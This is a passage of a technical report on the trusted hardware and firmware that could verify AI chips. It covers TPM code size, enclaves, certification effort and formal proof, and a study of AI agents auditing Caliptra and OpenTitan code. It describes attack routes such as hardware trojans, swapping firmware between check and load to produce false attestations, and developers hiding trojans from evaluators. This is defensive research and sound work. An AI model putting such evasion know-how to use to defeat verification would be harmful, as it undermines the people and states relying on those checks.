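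### The TPM reference code

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that maintains the TPM standard, publishes a reference implementation. Google's *Official TPM 2.0 Reference Implementation*, a copy of that code, includes a simulator that imitates a TPM so that programmers can test software without the chip. Before version 1.83, Google's copy followed a Microsoft repository. Sokrates' *microsoft / ms-tpm-20-ref Components & Dependencies* (2022), a report from an automated code-analysis tool, gives 63,492 lines for the Microsoft repository on 30 January 2022. Its folders add up as follows:

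| Part of the reference code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Shared header files | 25,578 |
| Support code, subsystems and event handling | 14,897 |
| Cryptography, including links to outside libraries | 10,918 |
| TPM commands | 6,052 |
| Two files at the top of the TPM folder | 2,489 |
| Platform code, which stands in for the chip's hardware | 1,897 |
| Simulator | 1,661 |

Without the simulator and platform code, an estimated 59,900 lines remain. That is close to the 64,100 estimated for Caliptra's Rust firmware, but the two totals are hard to compare because 43% of the TPM lines are in header files, which Rust does not use. The TPM's source code folders contain only about 31,200 lines.

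The command folder has 129 files that average 47 lines each, so most of the processing must happen in the shared code that the commands call. Deleting nine-tenths of the command code would remove only about 5,400 lines, plus any support code that only the deleted commands used. A verification module that needed just a few TPM commands might therefore still need much of the shared code.

The total is uncertain. Sokrates lists the 63,492 lines as 48.6% of the repository's "main code", which would imply a total of about 131,000 lines, but gives no explanation of the other half. The count also excludes the outside libraries that do much of the cryptographic arithmetic, and these can be larger than the TPM code.

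### How far a product's firmware may differ

*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, a 2023 paper about running a TPM in software, says that hardware TPMs run Microsoft's reference code, but it cites no manufacturer's firmware as evidence. If every hardware TPM did run that code, the size of the reference code would be a good measure of the size of their firmware.

Manufacturers' security targets suggest a looser relationship. A security target is the document that defines what a product contains and which security claims an evaluator should test. *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2X TPM Firmware 1.769 Security Target* (Collart, 2022) lists a cryptographic library called NesLib in the firmware of an STMicroelectronics (ST) TPM. Nuvoton's *NPCT7xx TPM2.0 rev 1.59 configuration ver 1.4.4.4 Security Target Lite* (2025) describes a separate cryptographic library in ROM,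 Nuvoton's own commands, and some functions unrelated to TPMs. Both products also have code for starting up and installing updates.

The licence in Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) lets manufacturers modify the reference code, and the specification leaves some behaviour to them, such as how the TPM encrypts data that it saves outside the chip. The reference code is therefore moderate evidence of how much code handles standard commands, but weak evidence of the size of a product's whole firmware.

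ST's firmware, like Caliptra's, contains repetition that a count of source lines would miss. The chip stores two independent copies of the TPM code, each with the commands, memory management and cryptographic library. A loader checks the integrity of the copy it is about to run. If an update fails halfway or one copy becomes corrupt, the other takes over. An inspector would have to check both copies, since they could be different versions. *Trusted Platform Modules ST33TPHF2X TPM Firmware 1.512 & 2.512* (Collart, 2021) describes the same firmware architecture in ST's TPMs for PCs, cars and industrial equipment, so some of that work would carry over to other products.

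Nuvoton encrypts its firmware updates, so an outsider cannot measure the code by reading an update file. The file's length would still roughly indicate how much code it contains, unless Nuvoton compresses or pads it.

### The hardware inside the evaluated boundary

The most detailed of these hardware descriptions is STMicroelectronics' *ST33K1M5C and ST33K1M5T C02 Security Target for composition* (2024). The ST33K1M5T, which ST aims mainly at the TPM market, has:

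- two Arm Cortex-M35P processor cores that run in lockstep, so that a fault in one shows up as a disagreement between them;
- 64 KB of working memory and up to 1,534 KB of flash;
- accelerators for AES, triple DES (an older cipher) and public-key cryptography;
- a random number generator and sensors for abnormal operating conditions.

The design also includes interfaces for smart cards and for near-field communication, the short-range radio link used in contactless payments. A TPM in a server has no obvious use for either, but the TPM version shares its hardware design with a sister product, the ST33K1M5C. An inspector checking for trojans would have to examine the unused circuits too. Reviewing the processor would require Arm's cooperation as well as ST's, because the Cortex-M35P is Arm's proprietary design.

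These functions resemble those of OpenTitan's Earl Grey, whose logic takes 2.2 to 2.5 million gate equivalents. The resemblance is only weak evidence that ST's chip is a similar size, because a list of functions omits details such as how much of each accelerator's area is used for masking.

A chip's memory capacity sets a rough upper limit on the size of its firmware. STMicroelectronics' product sheet for the ST33KTPM, a TPM in the same family, lists 192 KB of non-volatile memory for user keys and data. If this comes out of the 1,534 KB of flash, the firmware can occupy at most 1,342 KB. If the chip also stores two equal copies of the firmware, as the ST33TPHF2X does, each can be at most 671 KB. Both limits are estimates and could be far above the real sizes. User storage alone doesn't indicate firmware size. DigiKey's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB 9672 Future-Proof Security Controllers* lists 51 KB of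 it for an Infineon TPM, but a chip with less room for keys could have just as much code.

Converting the 671 KB limit into lines of code would be almost meaningless. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) reports the trusted software for a demonstration on three kinds of enclave:

| Trusted source code | Binary size | Bytes per line (estimate) |
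|---|---|---|
| 838 lines | 27.5 KB | 33 |
| More than 43,000 lines | 4.2 MB | Up to 98 |
| 287,000 lines | 355 KB | 1.2 |

The version with the most source code has a binary less than a tenth the size of the 43,000-line version's. A source tree can include drivers that a given build leaves out, and a binary can include libraries whose source is hard to count. At these ratios, 671 KB could correspond to between about 7,000 and 540,000 lines.

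The scope of each evaluation matters as much as the size figures. ST's 2024 security target covers the chip and some built-in firmware, but the TPM firmware that runs on it is evaluated separately. Nuvoton's security target covers both the TPM's hardware and its firmware, but excludes the computer's BIOS (its start-up firmware) and other host software. Nuvoton explains that a TPM generally contains all the trusted functions except the root of trust for measurement, the code that takes the first measurement of the computer. The main processor runs that code. A TPM can therefore put a valid signature on a false measurement, as Caliptra can if the host chip sends it a false measurement.

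ST's factory is also part of the trusted computing base for a TPM's identity. According to Collart's 2022 target, equipment outside the chip generates each TPM's endorsement key, the private key that proves the TPM is genuine. A server stores the key encrypted until another machine writes it to the chip. Someone who controlled this equipment could copy a TPM's identity without touching its hardware, and reading all of the TPM's firmware would not reveal the copy.

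### Separate security processors

Apple's security documentation describes the Secure Enclave in its phones as a separate subsystem with its own processor, boot ROM, encryption engine and random number generator. The enclave runs a customised version of L4, a family of microkernels (deliberately small operating-system cores). It keeps its working data in part of the phone's main memory, so it needs extra hardware to encrypt that region and detect changes to it.

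The use of a microkernel suggests that the core of the operating system is fairly small. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), a paper about protecting computation on encrypted data, puts seL4, an open microkernel from the same family, at tens of thousands of lines of code. That figure is weak evidence for the size of Apple's microkernel, and the drivers and security services that run on top of the kernel would add more code.

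The open designs are a better guide to the size of this type of enclave. Ciani and colleagues fitted an adapted OpenTitan into 1.7 mm² of a larger chip, but they left out several parts that a product would need. The comparison is also only rough because Apple's processor and memory arrangement differ from OpenTitan's.

### Isolated execution modes

The other kind of secure enclave runs on the main processor. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program, while Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protect whole virtual machines. Keystone is an open design for RISC-V processors. Much of SGX is implemented in microcode, the instructions inside a processor that carry out its more complicated operations. The other three rely more on a monitor, a privileged program that controls which memory each piece of software can use.

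Intel does not publish SGX's microcode, but *CCX* (2026) gives some idea of how much logic it contains. CCX reproduces the full SGX architecture as firmware for Arm processors with CCA in 4,462 lines of added code. This is weak evidence about Intel's own microcode, because CCX reuses cryptography and other functions already in Arm's firmware.

The 4,462 lines are also a poor measure of the trusted computing base because they exclude the existing firmware. CCX adds less than 1% to Trusted Firmware-A, an open-source project with about 593,000 lines, of which about 143,000 are the mbedtls cryptographic library. Trusted Firmware-A supports chips from many companies, so any one build probably contains only part of the code, but that part could still be many times larger than CCX.

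*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* gives a more complete breakdown for Argos, a system that lets a server prove it carried out the right computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. Its trusted software consists of an 18,000-line monitor, an 870-line runtime that provides basic services to the program, a 20,000-line encryption library and an application of 1,000 to 20,000 lines. The total is about 40,000 to 60,000 lines, depending on the application. Argos's security does not depend on Linux, which has 28 million lines, or on the BIOS, which has 1.5 million. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves each contain a Linux kernel, so their trusted software runs to millions of lines.

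Two design choices kept Argos small. Its designers wrote the 870-line runtime to replace Gramine, a general-purpose runtime with 20,000 lines. They were also able to remove the monitor's protections against side channels, which are leaks of secrets through timing or shared hardware, because the data stays encrypted. Designers might be able to shrink a verification module in a similar way if the parties only needed its measurements to be correct, although the module would still have to keep its signing key secret.

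Argos's totals exclude the firmware inside its discrete TPM, the microcode that helps launch the monitor, and the code for system management mode, a highly privileged processor mode. None of these is public, so the paper treats them as hardware. Adding the TPM reference code, estimated at 59,900 lines, would raise the smaller total from about 40,000 lines to about 100,000.

### The main processor as part of the enclave

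Argos's attestation process shows where its security depends on the main processor:

1. The processor launches the monitor, and two TPM registers record measurements of it.
2. The monitor uses the processor's memory-translation circuits to keep other software and attached devices out of the enclave's memory.
3. The program runs. The monitor then puts a hash of the program, its messages and its starting state into a third TPM register.
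4. The TPM signs the registers.

A trojan in the memory-translation circuits could let the operating system write to the enclave's memory and change the program after the monitor had measured it. The monitor would still run exactly as written and the TPM would still produce a valid signature, but the claim about the computation would be false. Reading all 18,000 lines of the monitor's code would not reveal the trojan.

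The same argument applies to SGX, TDX, CCA and Keystone. The main processor executes the monitor's instructions, enforces the monitor's memory rules and handles the enclave's data unencrypted inside its cores. (In Argos, the data remains encrypted, but the program's instructions do not.) A modern server processor has tens of billions of transistors, while Earl Grey's logic has about 10 million. By this estimate, an enclave's hardware base is at least a thousand times larger than the logic of a discrete root of trust.

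The gap in design-review effort would be smaller, because much of a large processor is cache memory and its cores are mostly copies of one design. That repetition would be much less help to someone inspecting the finished chip.

A discrete TPM also depends on the main processor for accurate measurements, but it keeps its signing key on a separate chip. A compromised main processor could send the TPM false measurements, but it could not easily copy the key and produce signatures on other machines. SGX keeps its signing key in an enclave on the main processor. In 2018, researchers used Foreshadow, a flaw in Intel processors, to extract an SGX attestation key.

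Engineers still have a reason to move the key out of a discrete TPM, because signing there is slow. In Argos's tests, a discrete TPM took 196 milliseconds to sign a message, while the monitor could do so in 0.136 milliseconds, about 1,400 times faster. The 2023 paper on software TPMs describes such a move, using an isolated mode on AMD processors. The design adds only 1,500 lines of new Rust code, but it also includes a cryptographic library, a small C library and the TPM reference code. The paper assumes that the cryptographic library and the reference code have no bugs. AMD's processor must then protect the TPM's secrets.

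If a verification module ran as an isolated mode on an AI server's main processor, the parties would have to trust that entire processor, however short the module's code was. A separate chip would be easier to inspect, but the parties would still have to trust whatever measured the AI chip and sent the results to the separate chip.

None of the figures in the table below is a gate count, and the grades apply to the component in the first column.

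| Component | Public size figure | Left out of the figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM 2.0 reference code | 59.9k lines (estimate) | Simulator, platform code, outside cryptographic libraries | Strong |
| ST33K1M5T hardware | Two cores, 64 KB working memory, up to 1,534 KB flash | Area of the logic | Weak |
| ST33KTPM firmware | Source not published; at most 1,342 KB (estimate) | Code in ROM | Weak |
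| Nuvoton NPCT7xx firmware | Source not published; reference code is a partial guide | Nuvoton's own commands and libraries | Weak |
| SGX microcode | Not published; 4.5k lines in CCX's Arm version | Functions that CCX reuses, main processor | Weak |
| Trusted Firmware-A, as used by CCX | 593k lines | Main processor | Strong |
| Argos | 40k–60k lines | TPM firmware, microcode, system management code, main processor | Strong |
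| Nitro Enclaves | Millions of lines | Main processor | Moderate |
| Software TPM on AMD | 1.5k new lines | Reused libraries, TPM reference code, existing monitor, main processor | Strong for the new code only |

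## How much work certification, laboratory testing and formal proof take

Buyers of a closed TPM cannot read its source code, so they rely on evaluators who can. The amount of work this takes varies widely. Two consultants audited Caliptra's firmware in 30 person-days, while the seL4 team spent about 20 person-years mathematically proving that the code of its small operating-system kernel was correct.

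### A Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

Common Criteria is the international scheme for certifying security products. Its Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, set how deeply evaluators examine a product. A product that meets EAL4 and some individual requirements from higher levels is rated "EAL4 augmented", or EAL4+. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, certified several versions of Nuvoton's NPCT7xx TPM at EAL4+ in 2026. ANSSI's *Certification report EUCC-3090-2026-35* (2026) lists Nuvoton as both the developer and the sponsor, the party that commissions the evaluation and normally pays for it. A private laboratory, SERMA Safety & Security, did the testing.

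An evaluation of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a security target, and the laboratory checks that it is consistent. Nuvoton's also had to match a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for TPMs in PCs.
2. The laboratory studies the developer's documents on the product's interfaces, architecture and modules. EAL4 is the lowest level at which the developer must also make source code available, but the evaluators only have to examine a sample of it.
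3. They check the user manuals and the developer's working practices. Nuvoton added two requirements here. ALC_DVS.2 makes the developer justify its security measures at the sites where it designs and makes the product, and ALC_FLR.1 calls for a procedure to track and correct flaws.
4. The laboratory reviews the developer's own tests, repeats some of them and adds others.
5. It searches for vulnerabilities and tries to attack samples of the chip.
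6. It sends a technical report to the certification body, which reviews the work and decides whether to issue a certificate.

The AVA_VAN grade sets how strong an attacker the evaluators imitate in the fifth step. They score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it needs. On the scale for smartcards and similar chips, a product meets AVA_VAN.4 (a "moderate" attacker) if every successful attack they can devise scores at least 25 points, and AVA_VAN.5 (a "high" attacker) if every one scores at least 31. ANSSI notes that this scale is more demanding than the default one, which applies to products such as software. Plain EAL4 requires only AVA_VAN.3, while Nuvoton's TPM has AVA_VAN.4. An STMicroelectronics product that France certified at EAL5+ in 2026 has AVA_VAN.5, according to sec-certs, a site that collects data on certificates.

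SERMA gave every evaluation task a pass, although it found that some cryptographic mechanisms did not conform to ANSSI's rules. The evaluators took these into account when they searched for vulnerabilities, and found none that a moderate attacker, the level targeted by the evaluation, could exploit. A national intelligence agency would have more time, money and equipment than that attacker.

Evaluation contracts are private, and neither the fee nor the number of person-days for the NPCT7xx appears to be public. SERMA's technical report is dated 11 March 2026 and ANSSI signed the certificate on 26 April, so the last stage took 46 days. That is only a small part of the total duration, since it excludes the earlier testing.

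The number of certificates is a poor measure of effort. Each one applies to a single version, and ANSSI's *Certificat EUCC-3090-2026-33* (2026), for example, covers only version 1.3.5.5. ANSSI signed it on the same day as the certificate for version 1.5.5.5, and SERMA tested both versions. ENISA's *Certificate EUCC-3090-2026-14* (2026), an entry in the EU cybersecurity agency's database, shows that version 1.4.4.4 had received its own certificate 67 days earlier, and sec-certs lists four more versions from 2025. SERMA presumably reused much of its earlier work, since the versions belong to one product family.

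A verification module's certificate is therefore valid for five years but may cover the running firmware for only a few months. When an update is released, the parties would have to pay for another evaluation, accept unevaluated code, or keep running the old version with any bugs it has. They should face this choice less often if the module has little updatable code.

### What FIPS 140-3 tests

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory checks a module against a fixed set of requirements, for example that its algorithms give the right answers and that it can erase its keys. Government validators then review the laboratory's report. The four levels differ largely in physical protection and in how the module authenticates its operators. FIPS testing is closer to a checklist inspection than to the open-ended search for attacks at AVA_VAN.4,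 so the two certificates are not interchangeable.

A FIPS validation also covers only a specific version of a product. Nuvoton (2024) announced a Level 1 validation, the lowest, for version 2.0 of its cryptographic library. By June 2026 version 3.3 was going through validation, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* lists it at the "comment resolution" stage, in which the laboratory answers the validators' questions. ELE Times reports that revision A2 of one of Nuvoton's server-management chips has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, while a newer review under another scheme covers the ROM code of revision A3, which added quantum-resistant signature checks. A buyer who saw both logos on a product page could easily assume that they applied to the same revision.

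### Thirty person-days on Caliptra

That other scheme is SAFE, an Open Compute Project programme in which approved security firms review data-centre firmware and publish a short report. The best public record of effort for any of these products comes from a SAFE review of Caliptra v0.9 by NCC Group. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) states that the firm also helped to design the programme.

*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) records 30 person-days of testing by two consultants between 16 August and 14 September 2023, with oversight and support from two more people. The consultants had the full source code, but the RTL was out of scope, and they consulted it only to understand the firmware and, briefly, to check the elliptic-curve hardware.

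They reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. The more alarming high-risk flaw was in the ROM, so it would have been permanent in a finished product. Caliptra checked firmware with a hashing accelerator that the host chip could also use, and the lock meant to keep them apart had a gap. A malicious host chip could interfere at the right moment so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware image but loaded and ran a malicious one. The other high-risk flaw was in the DICE Protection Environment, where adding one identity could change the key that Caliptra used to sign for another.

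The Caliptra team fixed 25 of the findings by 13 October and accepted the risk of the remaining one, which was informational. One of the 26 was found only during the retest of the fixes. The auditors wrote that the firmware had hundreds of "unsafe" Rust blocks and that they had too little time to review them all, so they gave priority to those an outsider could reach. More time would probably have produced more findings, since the audit had yielded nearly one per person-day and some code was still unread.

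In thirty person-days, the auditors found serious mistakes in a young design, but they did not have time to review every unsafe block in its firmware and looked at very little of the RTL.

### Laboratory attacks on OpenTitan

Testing against physical attacks takes a different kind of work. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes the German research institute's tests of Earl Grey engineering samples and production chips. Its staff opened the packages with chemical etching and precision milling. They measured signals that might leak keys (side-channel analysis) and used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to make the circuits misbehave (fault injection). Transistors give off faint light when they switch, which the team used to locate the security-critical parts of the chip. The targets included OTBN, the memory, the Ibex processor and the cryptographic accelerators.

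The institute has not published the results of each attack or how much staff effort the work took. lowRISC (2026) reports that the work led to several hardening measures that will benefit future chips. The evaluators evidently found things worth improving, but outsiders cannot tell how serious the weaknesses were or whether chips already in Chromebooks share them. Other laboratories can repeat the tests because OpenTitan's test catalogue is open-source.

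Fraunhofer's laboratory site has a Common Criteria certification at EAL7, which does not cover the chips tested there. Nuvoton's OpenTitan chip, the NPCR1, was still "targeting" certification in September 2026, according to Antmicro (2026), which makes simulation tools for the chip. The targets are FIPS 140-3 Level 1, with Level 3 for physical security, and a Common Criteria protection profile for security chips that requires AVA_VAN.5. No certificate for the NPCR1 appears to be public, and Nuvoton's TPM and library certificates do not cover it.

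### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, while tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. The team behind the seL4 kernel wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, then used a proof-checking program to prove that the C code could never deviate from it. In 2009 the team reported a proof of about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The work exposed 144 bugs in addition to the 16 that testing and early use had found.

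About 11 of the 20 person-years went into the proof of seL4 itself, and the rest into tools and methods. The team expected the proof of a similar kernel to take six person-years. The table scales these figures to the 37,000 lines of Caliptra's core firmware. This scaling assumes effort grows in proportion to the number of lines, though it could grow faster where parts of the code interact.

| Basis | Person-years for seL4 | Per 1,000 lines | Caliptra core (estimate) |
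|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a similar kernel | 6 | 0.7 | 26 person-years |
| Proof of seL4 itself | 11 | 1.3 | 47 person-years |
| All proof work, with tools | 20 | 2.3 | 85 person-years |

At 220 working days a year, the middle estimate is about 10,300 person-days, over 300 times the effort of NCC Group's audit. The ratio is probably too high, because v0.9 was likely shorter than today's firmware.

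These are historical rates for human experts. By late 2026, AI systems were writing long machine-checked proofs in mathematics far faster than people could, so proving firmware correct may now take much less labour. No one appears to have published an AI-written proof of a complete root of trust yet, in firmware or hardware, from which to calculate a new rate.

Proofs that took little work to write would suit rival states, because each side could run its own proof checker and would not have to trust the person or program that wrote the proof. People would still have to agree on the specification, which for seL4 was about 4,900 lines long. If a specification omitted the rule that only certain callers may issue a command, firmware that did not check the caller could still be proved to meet it.

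The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, but the assumption about start-up code matters for a root of trust because start-up is much of what it does. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that formal guarantees about real systems are unreliable in practice, and recommends a continuing search for counterexamples. A proof about a chip's RTL would also not show that the factory had built the chip to match it.

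### Certificates between rival states

Other countries do not always accept a Common Criteria certificate at its full grade. Under the international recognition agreement, other members accept Nuvoton's EAL4+ certificate only as EAL2 with ALC_FLR.1, a level that does not require source code. China and Russia are not members. ANSSI itself warns that certification does not guarantee that a product is free of exploitable vulnerabilities.

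The evaluation also depends on the developer's cooperation. Nuvoton supplied the documents, and at EAL4 the laboratory can examine only a sample of the source code. This works well against accidental flaws, which an honest developer wants to find. A dishonest developer could leave a trojan out of the documents, or submit clean chips for evaluation and ship different ones. Site audits make it harder for outsiders to tamper with a product, but offer little protection against the company's own management or government.

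Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for decades. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a 2019 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Brotz sets a stricter test than a commercial certificate does, requiring that equipment have the agreed functions and no others. Inspectors would compare the output of each development step, from requirements to finished equipment, with the trusted output of the step before. Once they trust a piece of machine code, they can check later copies against the trusted one bit by bit. It is hard to show that two different forms of a design, such as source code and a netlist, do the same thing and nothing more. Brotz notes that many of the tools for this are still research projects or do not exist.

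*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working paper by Cankaya, advises rival states not to rely on mutually trusted chips at all. One reason is that a trojan can be made by changing only the dopants, the impurities that set how a transistor behaves. Such a trojan adds no gates and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it.

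Cankaya also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system." The quotation is probably from *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which the working paper links to. The 2016 paper proposes a way to verify warheads that protects secrets without electronics or software. If it is the source, the quotation comes from researchers arguing for an alternative, and it predates recent progress in automated proof.

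The record in arms control nevertheless supports it. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) states that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted inspection system, because it is so hard to show that hidden switches do not exist. Rival laboratories have examined each other's hardware. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) describes how a Russian weapons laboratory evaluated a processor that Sandia had built for such inspections, then used the experience to develop its own.

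Kütt and Glaser built their prototype around a much simpler chip, the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. Earl Grey's logic alone has more than 2,000 times as many. The 6502's designers are very unlikely to have planned a back door for warhead inspections.

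## What AI audits have found in root-of-trust code

NCC Group's consultants ran out of time before reviewing all the risky code in Caliptra's firmware. AI agents can now go through every file of Caliptra's runtime firmware in about two hours for under $200. The most detailed evidence comes from Mjolnir, a tool that MacDonald and colleagues tested on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT in late 2026. It found dozens of security bugs that the projects' maintainers had not known about, but in a separate test it missed at least half of the known bugs.

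### How Mjolnir works

Automated bug finders often look for crashes, which works poorly on a root of trust because a serious flaw may only make the firmware execute a command it should have rejected. Of the 34 known bugs in the separate test, 15 involve missing authorisation, faulty authentication or signature checks, or a gap between checking data and using it. To recognise such a bug, an agent needs information on which callers and inputs each part of the chip should trust. Every agent in a scan therefore receives the project's threat model, a document of at most 90 lines that lists what the root of trust protects and the main ways to attack it.

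A scan has six stages:

1. A "Project Expert" agent surveys the code and documentation and writes a summary. This includes deliberate oddities, such as OpenTitan's repeated checks, that other agents might mistake for bugs.
2. A separate auditor agent examines each source file, searches the rest of the code for related functions, and reports suspected bugs.
3. Another agent merges reports that have the same root cause.
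4. A reviewer agent tries to refute each remaining report. It may call a bug exploitable only if it can give a step-by-step argument from the source code.
5. Another agent writes a test that should trigger the bug, and runs it in the project's own test environment. For RTL, this is a simulation of the circuit.
6. The reviewer agent inspects the test and its output, and rejects any test that replaces the code it is supposed to examine.

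An automatic check also marks a test as unverified if the test changed anything except test code. A failed test does not close a report by itself, because a simulation cannot reproduce some things, such as an attacker disturbing the chip with a laser.

### Scans of six targets

The six targets total 72.2k lines: Caliptra's runtime firmware, its DPE and part of its MCU firmware; OpenTitan's ROM_EXT and the top level of Earl Grey's RTL; and OpenPRoT's platform services. The agents had no web access or revision history, so they could not look up later fixes. Most scans used Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap Google model.

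For comparison, the team also gave single agents a generic security prompt. Some could search the whole source directory, while others saw one file at a time and had no tools. The 27 runs on Caliptra's runtime firmware ended with 348 open reports. Three Caliptra maintainers labelled 138 of these as real or false, without knowing which model or method had produced them. Precision is the share of labelled reports that were real:

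| Method (three runs each) | Open reports per run | Real / labelled | Precision | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.0 | 24 / 24 | 100% | $180.03 |
| Mjolnir, Gemini 4 Argon | 22.7 | 10 / 12 | 83.3% | $31.16 |
| Mjolnir, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 3 / 3 | 100% | $7.62 |
| Single Flash agent, whole directory | 4.7 | 11 / 14 | 78.6% | $3.50 |
| Same, without threat model | 5.0 | 10 / 15 | 66.7% | $3.79 |
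| Single Flash agents, one per file | 33.0 | 9 / 12 | 75% | $4.60 |
| Same, without threat model | 26.3 | 9 / 12 | 75% | $4.29 |

Flash cost more than Argon despite its lower price per token because it processed over five times as much text. Sonnet's perfect score covers only three reports because its reviewer agent closed 97% of the reports it received. Project knowledge helped Flash, as Mjolnir's precision fell to 76.2% without the threat model and to 80% without the Project Expert.

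The one-per-file agents produce 33 reports per run. At 75% precision, an estimated 25 of these would be real, three times as many as Mjolnir's. However, the precision figure comes from only 12 labels, and the 25 may include duplicates because these agents do not merge them.

The maintainers often disagreed about what counted as a bug. A second maintainer labelled 56 of the same reports and a third labelled nine of those, and their raw agreement was 51%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was −0.04. The second maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a bug on its own, and rejected 32 of the 56, while the first rejected 15. MacDonald and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with Caliptra, settled the 26 disputes themselves and ruled that 20 of the bugs were real. The comparison changes little if every disputed report is left out.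 Mjolnir on Flash then scores 18 out of 18, and the best single agent scores 81.8%. Inspectors from rival states would probably disagree more than maintainers of the same project.

The team ran Mjolnir with Flash once on each of the other five targets. Maintainers confirmed nine new bugs in the MCU code, three in ROM_EXT, five in Earl Grey's RTL, ten in OpenPRoT and none in the DPE. They rejected two reports. These 27 bugs and the 37 real reports from Caliptra's runtime firmware make up the paper's total of 64 confirmed findings. One Flash scan of all six targets would cost an estimated $587, or about $8 per thousand lines, not counting the maintainers' time.

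### The bugs Mjolnir missed

To measure how much Mjolnir misses, the team searched 295 changes made after the March 2026 release of Caliptra's core firmware for fixes to security bugs already in that release. They found 34. Five have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Maintainers fixed another 22 without issuing a CVE, and the remaining seven were hardening fixes, such as wiping a secret from memory after use. All the fixes came after the two Gemini models' training cutoff, so the models are unlikely to have seen them.

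Mjolnir found 10 of the 34 bugs with Flash and 17 with Argon, while the best single agents found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon. Each method had only one run per model, so part of the gap could be luck. With Flash, Mjolnir's auditor agents spotted 18 of the bugs, but its reviewer agent wrongly dismissed 8 of them. With Argon, the auditors spotted 19 and the reviewer wrongly dismissed 2.

Argon found every bug that Flash did, so using both models would have found no more than Argon alone. Both missed the same ten of the 22 bugs fixed without a CVE. To find most of these, an agent would have had to compare the code with an outside standard or track the hardware's state across resets. Only one of the five CVEs was rated high severity, and both models found it. It was a flaw in checking MCU firmware updates, and Caliptra (2026) credits Nvidia's security researchers with finding it.

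### A missing check and a false attestation

An early prototype of Mjolnir found one of the five CVEs, the missing permission check. Caliptra takes commands from several parts of the host chip, some with more privileges than others. A few commands include a memory address for Caliptra to use. For some of these, the firmware checked neither the caller's privilege level nor the address, so a less trusted part of the chip could make Caliptra access memory on its behalf. Caliptra's *Unverified AXI Address in Subsystem Mode Commands Enables Denial of Service* (2026) rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10. An attacker could use it to cause a denial of service, and any further damage depends on how the chip company has connected Caliptra. Four more of the 34 bugs are missing privilege checks on other commands.

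Another CVE is more worrying for a verification module. According to Caliptra (2026), the ROM could check a firmware image during an update and then load it from memory that another part of the chip could still change. An attacker who already controlled the MCU's firmware could swap the image between the check and the load. Caliptra would then run the attacker's code while its attestation still reported the approved image. NCC Group had found a similar gap in an earlier version in 2023. Flash's auditor agent reported the new flaw, but the reviewer agent dismissed it.

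### Bugs per thousand lines

The known bugs give a rough density for Caliptra's core firmware:

34 bugs ÷ 37.0 thousand lines ≈ 0.9 per thousand lines (estimate)

This is a floor, because the list includes only bugs that somebody had found and fixed by late October 2026.

Dividing the 64 confirmed findings by the size of the code would not give a valid bug density. The total counts a bug again each time another run reports it, and the 37 findings from Caliptra's runtime firmware come from nine runs. The 24 from Flash are about 16 distinct issues, if reports within ten lines of each other in the same file describe the same issue. Argon's three runs left 35 distinct issues open, of which about 29 would be real at 83.3% precision.

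| Code | Basis | Bugs | Per 1,000 lines (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra core | Known bugs, fixed April–October 2026 | 34 | 0.9 |
| Caliptra runtime | Distinct issues, three Flash runs | 16 | 1.3 |
| Caliptra runtime | Distinct issues, three Argon runs | 29 (estimate) | 2.3 |
| Other five targets | One Flash run each | 27 | 0.5 |

More runs would probably raise these figures. The team ran Flash five times on the runtime firmware and got 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey has missed from the numbers seen once and twice. Five issues appeared in exactly two runs, so the same formula gives:

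25 + (4/5) × 16² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 45 issues (estimate)

By this estimate, five runs had found a little over half of what Flash would eventually report, and Flash might miss some bugs no matter how many times it was run.

All these densities use a broad definition of a bug that includes missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker can also, for example, tamper with the chip physically. Counting only the five CVEs gives 0.14 per thousand lines. Google's 2025 review of Intel's TDX firmware, which used Gemini alongside manual analysis, gives similar figures. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that new features had added 34,862 lines. The reviewers found five vulnerabilities, including one that let the host's software take over a protected virtual machine. That is also 0.14 per thousand added lines, although some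 of the flaws may be in older code. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* mentions another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements, which would bring the figure to about 1.1.

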